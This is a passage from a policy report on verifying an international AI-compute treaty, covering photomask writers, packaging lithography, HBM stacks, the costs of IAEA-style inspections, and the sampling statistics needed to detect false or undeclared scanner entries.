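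Some chipmakers run their own mask shops, called captive shops, while merchant shops sell to anyone. Captive shops had 64% of a $4.0 billion market in 2018, according to SEMI's *Renaissance in the Photomask Market* (2019). Photronics reports that work has shifted towards merchants more recently. It has 11 plants, including two in China, though some of its masks are for display panels. Envalith's *Tekscend Photomask Corp* reports that Tekscend has eight plants and had 37.8% of the merchant market in 2024. Photronics names nine competitors, at least two of them Chinese.

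An EUV mask registry would involve few new companies. Trojer and colleagues name five chipmakers as needing fast mask production, and the same five use EUV scanners in volume. A registry of all masks would be much larger, since Photronics alone had about 636 customers in 2025.

### How much writer time one undeclared chip needs

A violator with a finished chip design needs a mask writer only briefly. The number of days on one machine is

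D = Σ (n × t) / (24 × u × y)

where n is the number of masks of each type and t is the hours needed to write one. The machine writes for a share u of the time, and a share y of its masks are good. The table assumes 85% for u and 80% for y. It covers only masks that need an electron beam, because laser writers can draw the rest.

| Chip and writer | Masks and assumed hours each | Writing hours | Days on one machine |
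|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm, multi-beam | 20 EUV at 12, 25 immersion at 10 | 490 | 30 |
| 3 nm, shaped-beam | 20 EUV at 120, 25 immersion at 48 | 3,600 | 221 |
| 7 nm without EUV, multi-beam | 50 immersion at 10 | 500 | 31 |
| 7 nm without EUV, shaped-beam | 50 immersion at 48 | 2,400 | 147 |
| 28 nm, shaped-beam | 20 fine masks at 9 | 180 | 11 |

The hours for shaped-beam writers are the least certain. Very long writing times also make errors more likely, so the second row may be too optimistic. Even so, an old machine could produce a 7 nm mask set in five months, and a treaty that listed only multi-beam writers would not cover it.

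One month on one machine is about 0.08% of the work that 100 multi-beam writers do in a year. A declared shop could write a violator's masks between other jobs and record the time as maintenance or as work on masks that failed, so the violator would not need to hide a writer. Printing Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take six or seven immersion scanners a year, more than 70 times as many machine-days as writing the masks on a multi-beam machine.

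The cost of a mask set would not discourage a government either. At TSMC's estimated 7 nm prices, the 80,000 wafers for those dies would cost about $750 million, and a $20 million mask set would add less than 3%.

### What inspectors could learn from masks

An inspector could usually tell from the right masks what kind of chip they make, but could not learn this from scanner usage records. An AI processor has large areas of repeated arithmetic circuits and wide connections to high-bandwidth memory. A memory chip is mostly a regular grid of cells, and a phone processor contains a mix of smaller blocks.

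Inspectors can infer very little about how many chips a fab makes from its masks. In the Huawei example, the fab could print all 80,000 wafers with one set of masks, even if it had to repeat 30% of the exposures and ran its scanners at half speed, and each mask would be in use for only about an eighth of the year. Photronics tells investors that demand for masks depends mainly on design activity, and that higher chip sales do not necessarily mean higher mask sales.

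EUV masks are a partial exception because they wear out. Russell puts the life of an experimental type of EUV pellicle at fewer than 10,000 wafers. A fab printing 120,000 wafers a year would need at least 12 such pellicles for each mask, and an inspector could compare the fab's pellicle orders with its declared output. But a fab can work without pellicles, as Micron does, and immersion pellicles last much longer.

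Combining mask identities with scanner logs would work better. If a scanner records which mask it used for each exposure, inspectors can count the wafers of a given design from a single layer. They divide the number of exposures by one plus the rework rate, so 123,600 exposures with one mask and 3% rework mean 120,000 wafers. A fab could still register an AI chip's mask under a phone chip's number, so inspectors would have to pull some masks from storage and compare them with the declared designs.

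Mask records would also help with small production runs, where scanner records are weakest. The 28 nm chips needed to match 16 H100s fit on 16 wafers, but the fab would still need a full set of about 60 masks. But that set would be difficult to find, because 600,000 masks a year is enough for about 10,000 sets of that size. The violator could also divide the order among several shops so that none had the whole design. Photronics reports that most of its customers already use more than one supplier.

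### Masks that a new registry would miss

The most serious gap is masks that already exist. Huawei's current AI chips have complete mask sets, and a fab could keep using them after a treaty came into force without contacting a mask shop. Drafters could require parties to declare these sets and seal or destroy them, but it would be hard to prove that nobody kept a copy, especially since fabs routinely keep duplicates of EUV masks. Shops also archive the design files, so they could rewrite a destroyed set in about a month.

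Old mask writers are a smaller problem that should shrink with time. Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that many mask shops serving older chip generations use tools nearing the end of their lives, and that a replacement can cost $20 million. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key*, both multi-beam suppliers are working on mid-range machines to replace these tools. Until that happens, a violator could buy a retired writer and keep it running for the few months the violator needed it.

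A violator could avoid masks by writing directly on the wafer with an electron beam, but this is far too slow for large-scale production. A field on the wafer has one-sixteenth the area of its mask, so at the same writing speed per unit of area, a pattern that takes 12 hours to write on a mask would take 45 minutes per field. A wafer with 80 fields would take 60 hours per layer, or more than four months for 50 layers.

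Canon's nanoimprint machines would not escape a registry of mask writers in the same way, because they need a template made by an electron-beam writer. But the template is the same size as the pattern on the wafer, so writing it takes about one-sixteenth as long as writing a normal mask.

### Keeping chip designs confidential

Mask data is far more sensitive than anything in a scanner registry, because a complete set reveals a chip's whole physical layout, which a competitor with a suitable fab could use to copy the chip. Photronics receives its customers' designs in confidence and warns investors that a data breach could expose it to lawsuits. It also has a few contracts with the US government. States would probably demand exemptions for military chips, and a violator could use the same exemptions to hide an AI processor.

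As a safeguard, a mask shop could send the treaty's inspectors a hash of every file it writes, without sending the files themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one shape in the file produces a different code. If inspectors later had reason to look at a design, they could compare hashes to check that the shop was showing them the original file.

A hash does not show whether the file describes an AI chip, and a shop could submit a valid hash for a falsely labeled AI design. Hashes also cannot show that two fabs are making nearly the same chip, because each fab corrects the shapes for its own process. Hashes are useful only if inspectors can sometimes open the files.

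Inspectors could open each file after a delay, when the design was less valuable. Once a chip is on sale, competitors can cut it open and study it anyway, as Ahmad and Wagner did with Huawei's phone processor. But a long delay would also help violators. If inspectors had to wait a year after the masks were delivered and the first wafers took 12 weeks, a fab making 80,000 wafers a year could finish about 60,000 before inspectors opened the file. At 20 good dies per wafer, that is 1.2 million dies.

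A better option is to compare designs on site. Both sides would agree on a program that reads the design files on an isolated computer inside the mask shop and reports only a few facts, such as the area of the die, the number of repeated arithmetic blocks and whether the die connects to high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would never see the layout. They could choose a few finished masks at random and have the shop compare them with the same files, using the equipment that already checks masks for defects.

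Nobody has shown that such a program would work against an owner who was trying to evade detection. The owner could divide an AI processor into several smaller dies or mix its arithmetic blocks with other circuits. The comparison would also take time on inspection machines, which are already the bottleneck. Checking one or two masks from a set is therefore much more realistic than checking all 70.

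### How export controls treat masks and writers

Export controls already cover some of this equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 states coordinate their export controls, lists mask-making machines by beam size and how accurately they place the pattern. It also lists EUV mask blanks and the masks for certain controlled chips. American rules put these items in the same entry as scanners. The 2024 Bureau of Industry and Security rule confirms that licence keys for chip-design software come under the same controls as the software itself, so the controls cover chip design as well as mask making.

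Treaty drafters could use these definitions to decide which writers to list, but inspectors would need the owner's help to measure beam size or accuracy, as they would for overlay. Listing every electron-beam mask writer and leaving out laser writers would be simpler, because an inspector can tell the two apart by looking.

### A supplement to the scanner list

Mask writers cannot replace scanners in the registry. A violator would have to hide one writer's work for a few weeks or months, and would not need a writer at all if it already had a mask set. But it would have to hide several scanners for as long as production continued.

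Listing the 300 or so electron-beam writers would still take little extra effort. It would mostly help against a secret mask shop, which would have to buy its equipment from very few suppliers. Photronics usually waits 12 months or longer for some of its writing and inspection machines, so reports of new orders could also give early warning.

The list would become more useful if the industry switched to larger masks. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a joint effort to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031. Christopher Progler, Photronics' technology chief, told Semiconductor Engineering that a larger format would require redesigning or replacing basically every mask-making tool. A registry that existed by then could record the new writers from the day they left the factory, although the old masks would still work in the old scanners.

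Mask records kept at registered scanners would be more useful than a list of mask writers. A treaty that registered every EUV and immersion scanner could require owners to log the mask used for each exposure and let inspectors compare a sample of those masks with the declared designs. Inspectors could then estimate how many of a fab's wafers carried AI chips, which they cannot do by counting its machines.

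## Lithography at the packaging stage: interposers and HBM

Inspectors can use a mask log to identify which wafers carry AI processors, but those processors are of little use until a packaging plant joins them to their memory. Packaging also uses lithography, and two treaty proposals would cover the equipment. Al Ramiah and colleagues put packaging machines in the third tier of their register, and Scher and colleagues count them as AI chip manufacturing equipment. The machines are poor candidates for a registry, and it would be much better to register the plants that use them and the memory that passes through those plants.

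### From separate dies to an accelerator

An AI accelerator usually holds one or more processor dies beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They all sit on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them. TSMC calls its method chip on wafer on substrate (CoWoS) and, according to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, has used it in volume since 2012. With a silicon interposer, the work goes roughly like this:

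1. The plant prints openings on a blank silicon wafer, etches deep holes and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals through the interposer.
2. It prints several levels of copper wiring on top.
3. It prints openings for tiny metal bumps. A machine called a bonder then places the processors and memory stacks on the bumps and joins them.
4. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the vias show, and prints wiring and larger bumps there.
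5. It saws the wafer into pieces and mounts each one on a substrate, a small circuit board.

TSMC offers three kinds of interposer. The first is a single piece of silicon of up to about 2,700 mm². The second is made of polymer and copper, with wires and gaps at least 2 µm wide. This wiring is called a redistribution layer because it spreads closely spaced connections over a larger area. The third is mostly polymer, but where dies meet it has small silicon bridges with copper lines less than 1 µm wide. One defect can spoil a large silicon interposer, whereas a plant can discard a defective bridge and use another.

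Assembling an HBM stack requires less lithography than making an interposer. The memory maker etches through-silicon vias into finished DRAM wafers, adds bumps, thins the wafers, and stacks and bonds the dies. Only the vias and bumps require lithography, and they are typically several micrometres wide or more.

Even a wire 0.4 µm wide is more than 30 times as wide as the finest wires in a 3 nm processor. A calculation for HBM suggests why coarse wiring is enough. A stack has 1,024 data wires, or 2,048 in the newest generation, and its edge is about 11 mm long. At a pitch of 4 µm, 2,750 wires fit along that edge. If every second wire is a ground wire, as in TSMC's polymer interposer, one layer carries 1,375 signals. An older stack therefore needs only one layer, and the newest needs two.

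### Packaging machines in 2026

Packaging plants have long used i-line steppers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging* reports that plants widely use two of them, Canon's FPA-5520iV and ASML's PAS 5500, for CoWoS and similar methods.

| Machine | Finest line (µm) | Overlay (µm) | Speed | Field or substrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML XT:260 | 0.4 | 0.035 | 270 wafers an hour | 300 mm wafers |
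| Canon FPA-5520iV, wide-field option | 0.8 | – | about 68 wafers an hour | 100 × 100 mm field |
| Nikon DSP-100 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 50 panels an hour | panels up to 600 × 600 mm |
| Nikon model due in fiscal 2027 | 1.5 | – | at least 65 panels an hour | panels |
| Panel stepper tested in 2021 | 3 | 0.91 | – | 250 × 250 mm field |

The Canon machine's line width and field come from Canon (2022). Its speed is an estimate for the standard model, based on a report by the technology site Fudzilla that ASML's machine is four times as productive.

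ASML entered this market late. Techzine's *First ASML scanner for advanced packaging delivered* reports that the company announced its first XT:260 delivery with its results for the third quarter of 2025. The machine puts an old technology, i-line light, to a new use. Raaijmakers (2024) notes in *ASML Investor Day takeaways* that ASML's first wafer stepper also used it, in 1986.

The lens in ASML's XT:260 scanner shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of the usual four, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260*. If the mask is the usual size, the field on the wafer grows from 26 × 33 mm to 52 × 66 mm, or about 3,400 mm². An ordinary scanner has to stitch several exposures together to print a large silicon interposer, as SemiWiki explains. The XT:260 can print TSMC's largest interposer in a single exposure.

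The lens also has a small numerical aperture, at most 0.35. Its calculated depth of focus is about 3.4 times that of an i-line scanner with an aperture of 0.65. Packaging needs the extra depth because the resist is thick and the wafers are often warped. The machine accepts wafers up to 1.7 mm thick, more than twice the usual 775 µm.

The packaging scanner's overlay of 35 nm is excellent for packaging but 27 times as large as the 1.3 nm of a recent immersion scanner, so an owner could not convert a packaging scanner into a machine for critical layers.

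### How many steppers a million accelerators need

The formula used earlier for a 3 nm production line also works for packaging. About 17 square interposers, each 2,700 mm², fit on a 300 mm wafer. If 15 of them become working accelerators, one million accelerators a year require 67,000 interposer wafers. The table is based on an assumed ten exposures per wafer: one for the vias, six for wiring, one for the bumps and two for the back.

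For the memory, it assumes eight stacks per accelerator, each with 12 DRAM dies and a base die. If a wafer yields 300 dies that survive stacking, the plant needs 347,000 wafers, each exposed four times for vias and bumps. This excludes the lithography that makes the DRAM circuits. Utilisation is 70% and rework 3%, as before.

| Work for one million accelerators a year | Wafers | ASML XT:260s | Older steppers at a quarter of the speed |
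|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposers of 2,700 mm² | 67,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Vias and bumps for HBM | 347,000 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **414,000** | **1.3** | **5.1** |
| Total with interposers of 4,500 mm² | 458,000 | 1.6 | 6.2 |

Two new machines or six old ones would therefore be enough. The last row of the table covers interposers 5.5 times the size of a standard field, which TSMC began developing in 2024. Only about ten of those fit on a wafer, but the number of machines needed hardly changes. If every exposure count in the table doubled, the base case would still need only three new machines or 11 old ones.

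At ASML's average i-line price of less than €6 million, six machines would cost under €36 million, about 15% of the price of one EUV scanner. They would also be easy to buy. Canon's *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) projects sales of 169 i-line machines for the year, for wafer fabs and packaging plants together, so six machines is about two weeks of sales.

### What changes when plants use panels

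Large square packages waste much of a round wafer, so manufacturers are starting to use rectangular panels. A 510 × 515 mm panel has 3.7 times the area of a 300 mm wafer and holds 81 of the 2,700 mm² interposers, nearly five times as many as the wafer does. TrendForce cites a report that TSMC plans a pilot line in 2027 with smaller panels, 300 mm on each side. Each of these would hold 25 of the same interposers.

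Lithography on panels uses machines that are not on any list of wafer scanners. Nikon's *Orders Begin in July for Digital Lithography System DSP-100* describes the DSP-100, which combines chip lithography with a lens array from Nikon's flat-panel display equipment. Nikon's *Development of a 1.5 µm Resolution Digital Lithography System* (2026) announces a faster model for coarser wiring, which owners can refit with optics for 1 µm lines. If each panel takes ten exposures and nine in ten interposers are usable, one DSP-100 could print the interposers for a million accelerators in less than half a year.

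Coarser panel tools might also be good enough. Chip Scale Review (2021) describes a test in which a panel stepper printed 3 µm lines with an overlay error of 0.91 µm. At that line width, with alternating ground wires, about 900 signals fit along the edge of an HBM stack, so a stack with 1,024 data wires would need two layers instead of one. Registering every machine capable of this would mean checking display factories and circuit-board plants as well as chip factories.

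Nikon's panel machines also work without masks. A computer converts the design into image data, which an electronic light modulator uses to form the pattern. A registry that relied on scanner logs of mask numbers would have nothing to record for these exposures, so inspectors would have to examine the design files instead.

### Why the steppers do not belong on the list

Packaging lithography meets the criterion of need well, because accelerators with HBM require it whichever scanners printed their processors. For example, TSMC lists Nvidia's V100 as a CoWoS product, even though the best dry scanners might be able to print the finest layers of the chip's 12 nm process, a refinement of TSMC's 16 nm process.

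A registry that covered only purpose-built packaging steppers would leave a violator plenty of alternatives. Most i-line scanners in wafer fabs can print 0.4 µm lines, and so can every KrF scanner, although both need more stitching and have less depth of focus than packaging steppers. Thousands of these scanners are in use.

The evidence on scarcity is more mixed. Raaijmakers (2025), in *ASML’s XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*, counts about ten suppliers competing to sell packaging lithography systems, including Canon, Onto Innovation and Veeco. But the Japanese business magazine FACTA, in *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026), reports that Canon has a monopoly in a type of machine essential for AI chips. It adds that a Canon product became the bottleneck in 2024, when TSMC was rushing to expand and Nvidia was pressing it for capacity. The product was presumably a packaging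 stepper, because Canon (2025) announced that TSMC had given it an award for supporting advanced packaging that year, partly for shortening installation times.

Both accounts can be true, because TSMC needed many productive machines quickly and depended on Canon for them, whereas a violator could wait longer, accept slower machines and buy them second-hand. A single old stepper could support nearly 200,000 accelerators a year, so even a severe shortage of new steppers would not stop a determined government.

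Packaging lithography tools are also widely used for purposes unrelated to AI. ASML markets the XT:260 for image sensors, displays and photonics as well as packaging. Scher and colleagues define equipment by its use, so the same machine would count as AI equipment in one plant but not in another. The draft's equipment annex could avoid this by leaving out packaging lithography.

### Registering plants, memory or bonders instead

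Scher and colleagues already propose a better approach in their article on production. It would monitor the making of HBM and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant where inspectors could not track production would have to stop making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in frontier accelerators and has no rival of similar scale or yield. They count only a handful of packaging plants worldwide and conclude that halting production would be feasible. Closing a packaging line would also cause less collateral damage than closing a fab, because the fab could keep printing phone processors.

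Inspectors can also count accelerators directly at a packaging plant, because each one is a separate object with memory stacks beside its processor. An output of one million a year is about 2,700 a day. Inspectors could record each accelerator at the final electrical test, when the plant has to switch it on anyway, and give it the serial number that the chip register requires. Checks at the gate worked for missiles, which need large vehicles, but they would be weaker here because a worker could carry an accelerator out in a bag.

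The millions of Ascend dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC show why inspectors need to follow chips to the packaging stage. A scanner registry could have been accurate without revealing the diversion, because TSMC printed the dies on its own machines in its own fabs. To catch this kind of diversion, inspectors have to compare the number of working dies leaving a fab with the number arriving at declared packaging plants.

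Rejects complicate the comparison because a plant could hide working accelerators among them. At the 75% packaging yield reported for Huawei's Ascend 910C, a plant that shipped one million accelerators would have started about 1.33 million and rejected about 333,000. The draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it should apply the same rule to rejects inside the plant.

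The greater danger is an undeclared packaging plant, which would be much easier to build than a secret fab because it needs no EUV or immersion scanners. It would still have to obtain processors and memory, so a list of packaging plants works best when inspectors also track both.

HBM is particularly suitable for tracking. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it, although a treaty would have to cover any Chinese producer as well. Most of it goes into AI hardware, unlike ordinary DRAM. Each stack could carry a serial number, and the totals should satisfy

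stacks made = stacks in accelerators + stacks in other products + stacks in stock + stacks destroyed

One million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each use eight million stacks. A 1% error in counting them would leave 80,000 unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 accelerators. The count would have to be very accurate to enforce a limit as low as 16 H100s, but it would reveal large-scale diversion without anyone having to register a stepper.

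Bonders are a weaker choice for now. The most precise kind, the hybrid bonder, presses copper pads together without solder. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML patents point to a hybrid bonder*, reports that Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for machines that bond individual dies this way. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool!*, report that most of Besi's hybrid-bonding business is in logic chips, concentrated at TSMC and Intel.

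That concentration would make a list of hybrid bonders short, but a violator could build accelerators without one by using solder bumps. The market is also becoming less concentrated. Both articles cite patent filings as evidence that ASML is developing its own hybrid bonder, and Hsiao says other makers of wafer-fab equipment are entering too. If future HBM could be stacked only by hybrid bonding, the machines would be worth listing. Collecting sales reports from their makers would take little effort and would allow the registry to add the machines later.

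### Accelerators that avoid HBM

A violator could avoid controls on HBM by using ordinary memory on a circuit board, as Google did with its first TPU. What this costs in speed depends on how often the processor has to fetch data:

P = min (F, B × I)

P is the speed the chip achieves and F is its peak speed. B is the memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers per second, and I is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. The table compares two versions of a processor, both with the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. One has HBM delivering 3 terabytes a second, and the other has ordinary graphics memory delivering 1 terabyte a second. Both bandwidths are illustrative.

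| Operations per byte | With HBM (trillion a second) | Without HBM (trillion a second) | Speed kept without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| 300 | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| 500 | 989 | 500 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 989 | 100% |

When a language model writes for a single user, the chip must read the model's weights again for each small piece of text, so it performs few operations per byte it reads. A chip without HBM would lose most of its speed on this work. The loss may be much smaller in training, which handles many examples at once and can reuse each weight many times. Engineers can also rearrange some calculations to fetch less data. A secret training project without HBM might therefore need one to about three times as many chips, not counting the extra time the chips spend exchanging data.

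These accelerators would also need no interposer if each used a single processor die. A plant that packages ordinary graphics chips could assemble them and would have no HBM deliveries to declare, so a treaty that defined AI packaging plants by their use of HBM would miss it. Drafters could instead require final-test records for any processor above a set speed, regardless of packaging, but this would cover many more plants that mostly serve makers of graphics cards and ordinary servers.

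## What each class adds to inspection work and cost

Every plant a treaty covers must admit inspectors, who need far longer to reach a fab, get inside and go through its records than to read a serial number. The cost of a registry should therefore depend more on the number of sites than on the number of machines. A simple model can test this for each tool class, using figures from organisations that already inspect industrial plants worldwide.

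### What existing inspectors do in a year

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, it covered 1,388 nuclear facilities and other locations, and its inspectors spent 14,777 days in the field on 3,155 verification activities. That is an average of 2.3 activities per site and 4.7 days per activity. Field days include travel and rest, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). Activities fell to just under 3,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

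The cost figures are for 2023, when the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications. Its regular budget for this work was €162 million, and it had another €28 million in extra funds. The regular budget alone comes to about €52,000 per verification, or €11,300 per field day, including the cost of analysts, laboratories, cameras and satellite images. The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors, so each spends an average of about 52 days a year in the field.

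The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer comparison for the older lithography tools, because it inspects ordinary chemical plants, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. It planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic.

### A model of inspector-days

The number of inspector-days a registry needs each year is

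W = Σ (v × F) + t × q × N

The sum runs over all sites. For each site, v is the number of visits a year and F is the fixed number of inspector-days per visit, however many machines the site has. N is the number of listed machines at the site, q is the share of them that inspectors check in a year, and t is the time each check takes.

The table assumes two visits a year, slightly below the IAEA's average. Each visit takes a fixed four inspector-days, because two inspectors spend two days each on travel, safety training, meetings and records. Inspectors check every machine once a year. A check takes a tenth of an inspector-day, or about 50 minutes, to find the machine, read its serial number and compare its light source and lens with the registry entry.

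In the model, the 314 working EUV scanners are at 20 sites, and 1,700 immersion scanners are at 130 sites, including those 20. The model assumes that 3,000 of the 9,000 older machines are in the same 130 fabs. The other 6,000 are in fabs that average 15 each, which adds 400 sites. The estimate of 400 is the least certain of these numbers.

| Machines listed | Number | Sites added | Days for site visits | Days for machine checks | Total days | Cost at the IAEA's rate |
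|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 314 | 20 | 160 | 31 | 191 | €2.2 million |
| Immersion ArF | 1,700 | 110 | 880 | 170 | 1,050 | €11.9 million |
| Older tools in the same fabs | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | €3.4 million |
| Older tools elsewhere | 6,000 | 400 | 3,200 | 600 | 3,800 | €43 million |
| **All** | **11,014** | **530** | **4,240** | **1,101** | **5,341** | **€60.5 million** |

Site visits take up 79% of the time. The average visit takes five inspector-days, including machine checks. This is close to the IAEA's 4.7, so the assumptions are not wildly optimistic.

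The yearly cost of listing a KrF scanner depends mostly on what else is at its site. It is about €1,100 in a fab that inspectors already visit, about €7,200 per machine in a separate fab with 15 older machines, and about €46,000 per machine in a workshop with only two.

The work each class adds also depends on the order in which the classes are listed. If a treaty already covered every older machine, inspectors would be visiting all 530 sites, and EUV and immersion scanners together would add only 201 days. The table starts with EUV because a treaty would have little reason to list the older tools first.

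The IAEA's rate is only a rough guide. Nuclear inspections need laboratory samples and special measuring equipment, and a scanner registry would need neither. But a body that covered only EUV scanners would still need lawyers, secure computers and a headquarters, so it would cost more than €2.2 million.

Even so, inspecting every lithography machine in the world would cost only €60.5 million, a quarter of the price of one EUV scanner. It would take about a third of the field days the IAEA already spends on nuclear sites, and about 100 inspectors, compared with 23 for EUV and immersion alone. Baker reaches a similar conclusion about data centres, estimating that inspections there would cost at most about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

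The inspection budget alone is a weak reason to leave out the older machines. A better reason is that covering them would achieve little for the roughly €46 million they account for in the total. Even a perfect list of them would force a violator producing on Huawei's scale to hide only one more immersion scanner, eight instead of seven.

Funding the registry might still be difficult. The IAEA safeguards department's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. A registry covering every class would cost about a seventh of the IAEA's regular budget for 2026, which pays for all the agency's work and is listed as €442.1 million in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*.

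### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | EUV | Immersion ArF | Older tools, same fabs | Older tools elsewhere | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 1,050 | 300 | 3,800 | 5,341 |
| Four visits a year | 351 | 1,930 | 300 | 7,000 | 9,581 |
| Half a day per machine check | 317 | 1,730 | 1,500 | 6,200 | 9,747 |
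| One in ten older machines checked | 191 | 1,050 | 30 | 3,260 | 4,531 |
| 1,000 older machines in workshops with two each | 191 | 1,050 | 300 | 7,264 | 8,805 |
| Sites with only older tools visited once in five years | 191 | 1,050 | 300 | 440 | 1,981 |

The main result fails if machine checks take long enough. Across all classes, checks take as much time as site visits if each check takes 0.385 inspector-days, or about three hours. Reading a serial number takes far less, but going through a year of pulse counts, upgrades and mask logs could easily take more. Inspectors would want those detailed records mainly for EUV and immersion scanners, so the result still holds for the older tools.

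Checking only one in ten of the older machines cuts the work on them by just a fifth, because inspectors still have to travel to all 400 extra sites.

Small workshops make a bigger difference. University laboratories and makers of specialised sensors may have only one or two steppers each. If 1,000 of the 9,000 older machines are in such workshops, two to each, the number of sites with only older tools rises from 400 to about 833, and the inspection work on older tools outside the main fabs almost doubles. Nobody knows how many such workshops there are, so listing the older classes could cost well above the estimate.

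The number of immersion sites is also uncertain, but it matters less. With 60 sites in total, immersion would add 490 inspector-days, and with 200 it would add 1,610.

Visiting the older sites once every five years reduces the cost of inspecting them by almost 90%. That would mean 80 visits a year, well within what the OPCW does. An owner could then go years without an inspection, which would be unacceptable for immersion scanners but might be tolerable for i-line machines.

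### Why a fab is harder to inspect than a reactor

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs filter their air and make everyone inside wear a suit that covers nearly the whole body. Inspectors would need training in these procedures, and they could bring in only equipment the owner had cleaned and approved. If yields dropped after a visit, the owner might blame the inspectors, so a treaty would need rules on who pays and what counts as proof.

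Lost production could cost far more than the inspectors do. An EUV scanner that prints 75 wafers an hour, on a line where each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, supports 3.75 finished wafers an hour. If a 3 nm wafer sells for $20,000 and the fab cannot make up the lost time, stopping the scanner for an hour costs $75,000. Stopping all 314 scanners for an hour once a year would cost the industry about $24 million, roughly ten times as much as inspecting them.

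Inspectors rarely need to stop a machine. They can read its serial number while it runs and leave more intrusive checks for planned maintenance. Patel estimates that an EUV scanner prints 90% of the time, which leaves almost 880 hours a year when it is not printing. In an AI chip fab, stopping a KrF scanner for an hour usually costs little, because these machines have spare capacity.

Visitors can also learn trade secrets just by walking through a fab, because the number and arrangement of etching and deposition machines reveal something about the process. However, fabs usually keep their scanners together in one area, under yellow light that does not expose the resist. Inspectors could follow a fixed route to that area while the owner covered screens and other equipment. This is another reason adding older scanners to the registry causes little extra trouble in a fab that inspectors already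 visit.

Cameras and seals could replace some visits. At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities and received data remotely from 167. A fab could have cameras at the doors that a scanner can fit through, where they would reveal almost nothing about how the fab makes chips. The number of cameras would depend on the number of sites, so using them would not change the main result.

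Inspectors could attach a scanner to the floor with a seal that would break if the machine were moved but not during ordinary servicing. The IAEA verified about 25,800 seals and similar devices in 2024, more than twice the number of lithography machines in the world. Its safeguards department also wants a secure way to track containers of nuclear material in transit without sending an inspector along. The same technology could track a scanner between fabs.

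### The chance of noticing a false entry

Inspectors do not have to check every machine to discourage false entries. A false entry might give the wrong model, for example, or list a scanner at a site it has secretly left. Suppose a registry has N entries, D of them are false, and inspectors pick n at random. The first pick is genuine with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing every false entry. The chance of finding at least one is

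P = 1 − [(N − D)(N − D − 1) … (N − D − n + 1)] / [N(N − 1) … (N − n + 1)]

When D is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^D. The table shows how many machines inspectors need to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

| Tool class | Entries | One false entry | Two false entries | Seven false entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 314 | 299 | 244 | 109 |
| Immersion ArF | 1,700 | 1,615 | 1,320 | 591 |
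| Older classes | 9,000 | 8,550 | 6,988 | 3,133 |

For EUV, inspectors should simply check every machine. One missing scanner matters, and checking all 314 takes only 31 inspector-days.

A violator would need seven immersion scanners to print Huawei's dies for a year. Inspectors who checked 20% of the immersion fleet would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of seven false entries, and checking 35% would raise that to 95%. Checking 591 machines instead of 1,700 would save only 111 of 1,050 inspector-days, because inspectors would still visit every site.

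Inspectors should not save more by skipping sites. If all seven false entries are at one fab, inspectors who check every machine at a random 35% of sites have only a 35% chance of finding them. If they check five of the 15 machines listed at every fab, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

These calculations assume that inspectors recognise every false entry they check, but they may miss one if the owner has attached a convincing false serial plate. If they have an 80% chance of recognising each false entry, checking 591 immersion scanners gives a 90% chance of success instead of 95%. Inspectors also have to choose the machines at random and announce their choices late, so that the owner cannot prepare only those machines.

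Inspecting a sample of machines in the older classes would mostly show that the list contains mistakes. If 2% of the 9,000 entries are wrong, checking about 150 machines gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Finding machines that nobody declared

An undeclared scanner is not on the list, so a random sample of the list cannot include it. The formula for P therefore does not apply, and checking all 11,014 entries would not help find it.

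Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. According to Baker, Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The IAEA still reaches a broader conclusion for some states than for others. Of the 137 states with the strongest standard agreements in 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75. In another 61, it could say this only about declared material, because it had not finished looking for undeclared activities.

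To find an undeclared scanner, inspectors have to start from evidence the owner did not supply, and the best such evidence is the makers' delivery records. For each model, the number delivered should equal the total declared as in use, in storage, in transit or scrapped. ASML's count of its EUV machines already balances this way. If an immersion scanner appears in ASML's records but not in any state's declaration, inspectors have its serial number and last known address.

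Service records can show whether a machine is still where the maker delivered it. Total parts orders are less useful, because seven hidden scanners would raise China's demand for immersion parts by about 2%, which could easily be normal variation. Individual orders are more useful if each major part has a serial number tied to one machine, because an order for a replacement lens for a scrapped scanner would be hard to explain.

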